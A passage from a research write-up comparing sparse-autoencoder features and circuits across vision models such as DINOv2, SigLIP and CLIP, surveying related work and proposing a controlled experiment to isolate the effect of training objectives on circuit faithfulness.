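Several features were active only in DINOv2, and most of these relate to three-dimensional space. They respond to lines that converge on a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, objects at different depths, the top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes. Features specific to SigLIP often respond to both a thing and its written form. One responds to star shapes and the word "star", and another to musical instruments and printed notes.

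The SigLIP features fit Ding and colleagues' finding that written words provide a separate route to a concept in CLIP. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, also reports features in DINOv2 that help to estimate depth. It used a separate dictionary but shares two authors with *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. The depth features respond to converging lines, shadows, and changes between finely and coarsely textured regions. The study covered only DINOv2, so it doesn't show that other models lack such features.

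Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's spatial features to its training objective, which rewards agreement between different crops of an image and the prediction of hidden patches. This is plausible, but the Base-size DINOv2 was trained to match a larger teacher model, with no patches hidden, so any effect of hidden-patch prediction must have come through the teacher. The other models may also have perspective features in earlier layers and lose them by the last. The residual replacement study mentions vanishing-point features in middle layers but doesn't specify which of its three models they came from.

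Even a shared feature can differ between models. The researchers optimised one image per model to activate the same feature. For a feature they named "brown grass", some models' images also contained birds, so the name fits those models less well. The "curves" feature was more strongly activated in DINOv2 than in the other models, especially by large curves, and DINOv2's images for simple features generally showed larger structures. These features come from the final layer, so they don't show whether L3#87, DINOv2's curve detector at layer 3, is also tuned to larger curves than its counterparts.

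Later work extends the approach to other pairs of models. *SPARC* learns one set of features shared by vision models such as DINO and models such as CLIP that also process text. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used captioned images to align DINOv2's features with those of a language model. DINOv2 could then classify ImageNet photographs given only the class names, about as accurately as with an earlier method that used an ordinary neural network to translate between features. Features learned without text can therefore be translated into a text model's features, although the translation had to be learned from captions.

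None of these methods compares circuits. With a shared dictionary for layers 1 to 3, researchers could do so by checking whether the same line features feed the same curve feature in each model.

### Isolating the training objective

A controlled experiment would use one architecture, such as a ViT-B/16 without registers, and one set of photographs that each have a label and a caption. Researchers would train five networks from different random starts on each of three objectives: predicting the labels, matching images with captions, and self-distillation without a larger teacher. All the networks would see the same crops for the same number of steps.

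The analysis would also have to be the same for every network. The autoencoders would need the same dictionary size and number of active features. Each network, including the supervised ones, would get a new linear classifier trained on its final class token. Researchers would then trace the same photographs in all fifteen networks and choose the curve and position detectors at random from those that pass a fixed test.

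The five random starts would show how large a difference has to be before the training objective is a likely cause. Suppose the circuits average 90% faithfulness in the supervised networks and 86% in the caption-trained ones. The objective probably matters if the supervised networks range from 89% to 91%, but the 4-point gap could easily be chance if they range from 80% to 97%.

Training fifteen networks would take a lot of compute, but some tests could use existing models. Comparing CLIP models with 16- and 32-pixel patches would show how much patch size matters, and comparing DINOv2 with and without registers would show how much registers matter. The simplest test would be to replace the supervised ViT's classifier with a linear layer trained afterwards on its output tokens. If faithfulness then fell from 94% to about 85%, the choice of classifier alone could account for DINOv2's lower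 score.
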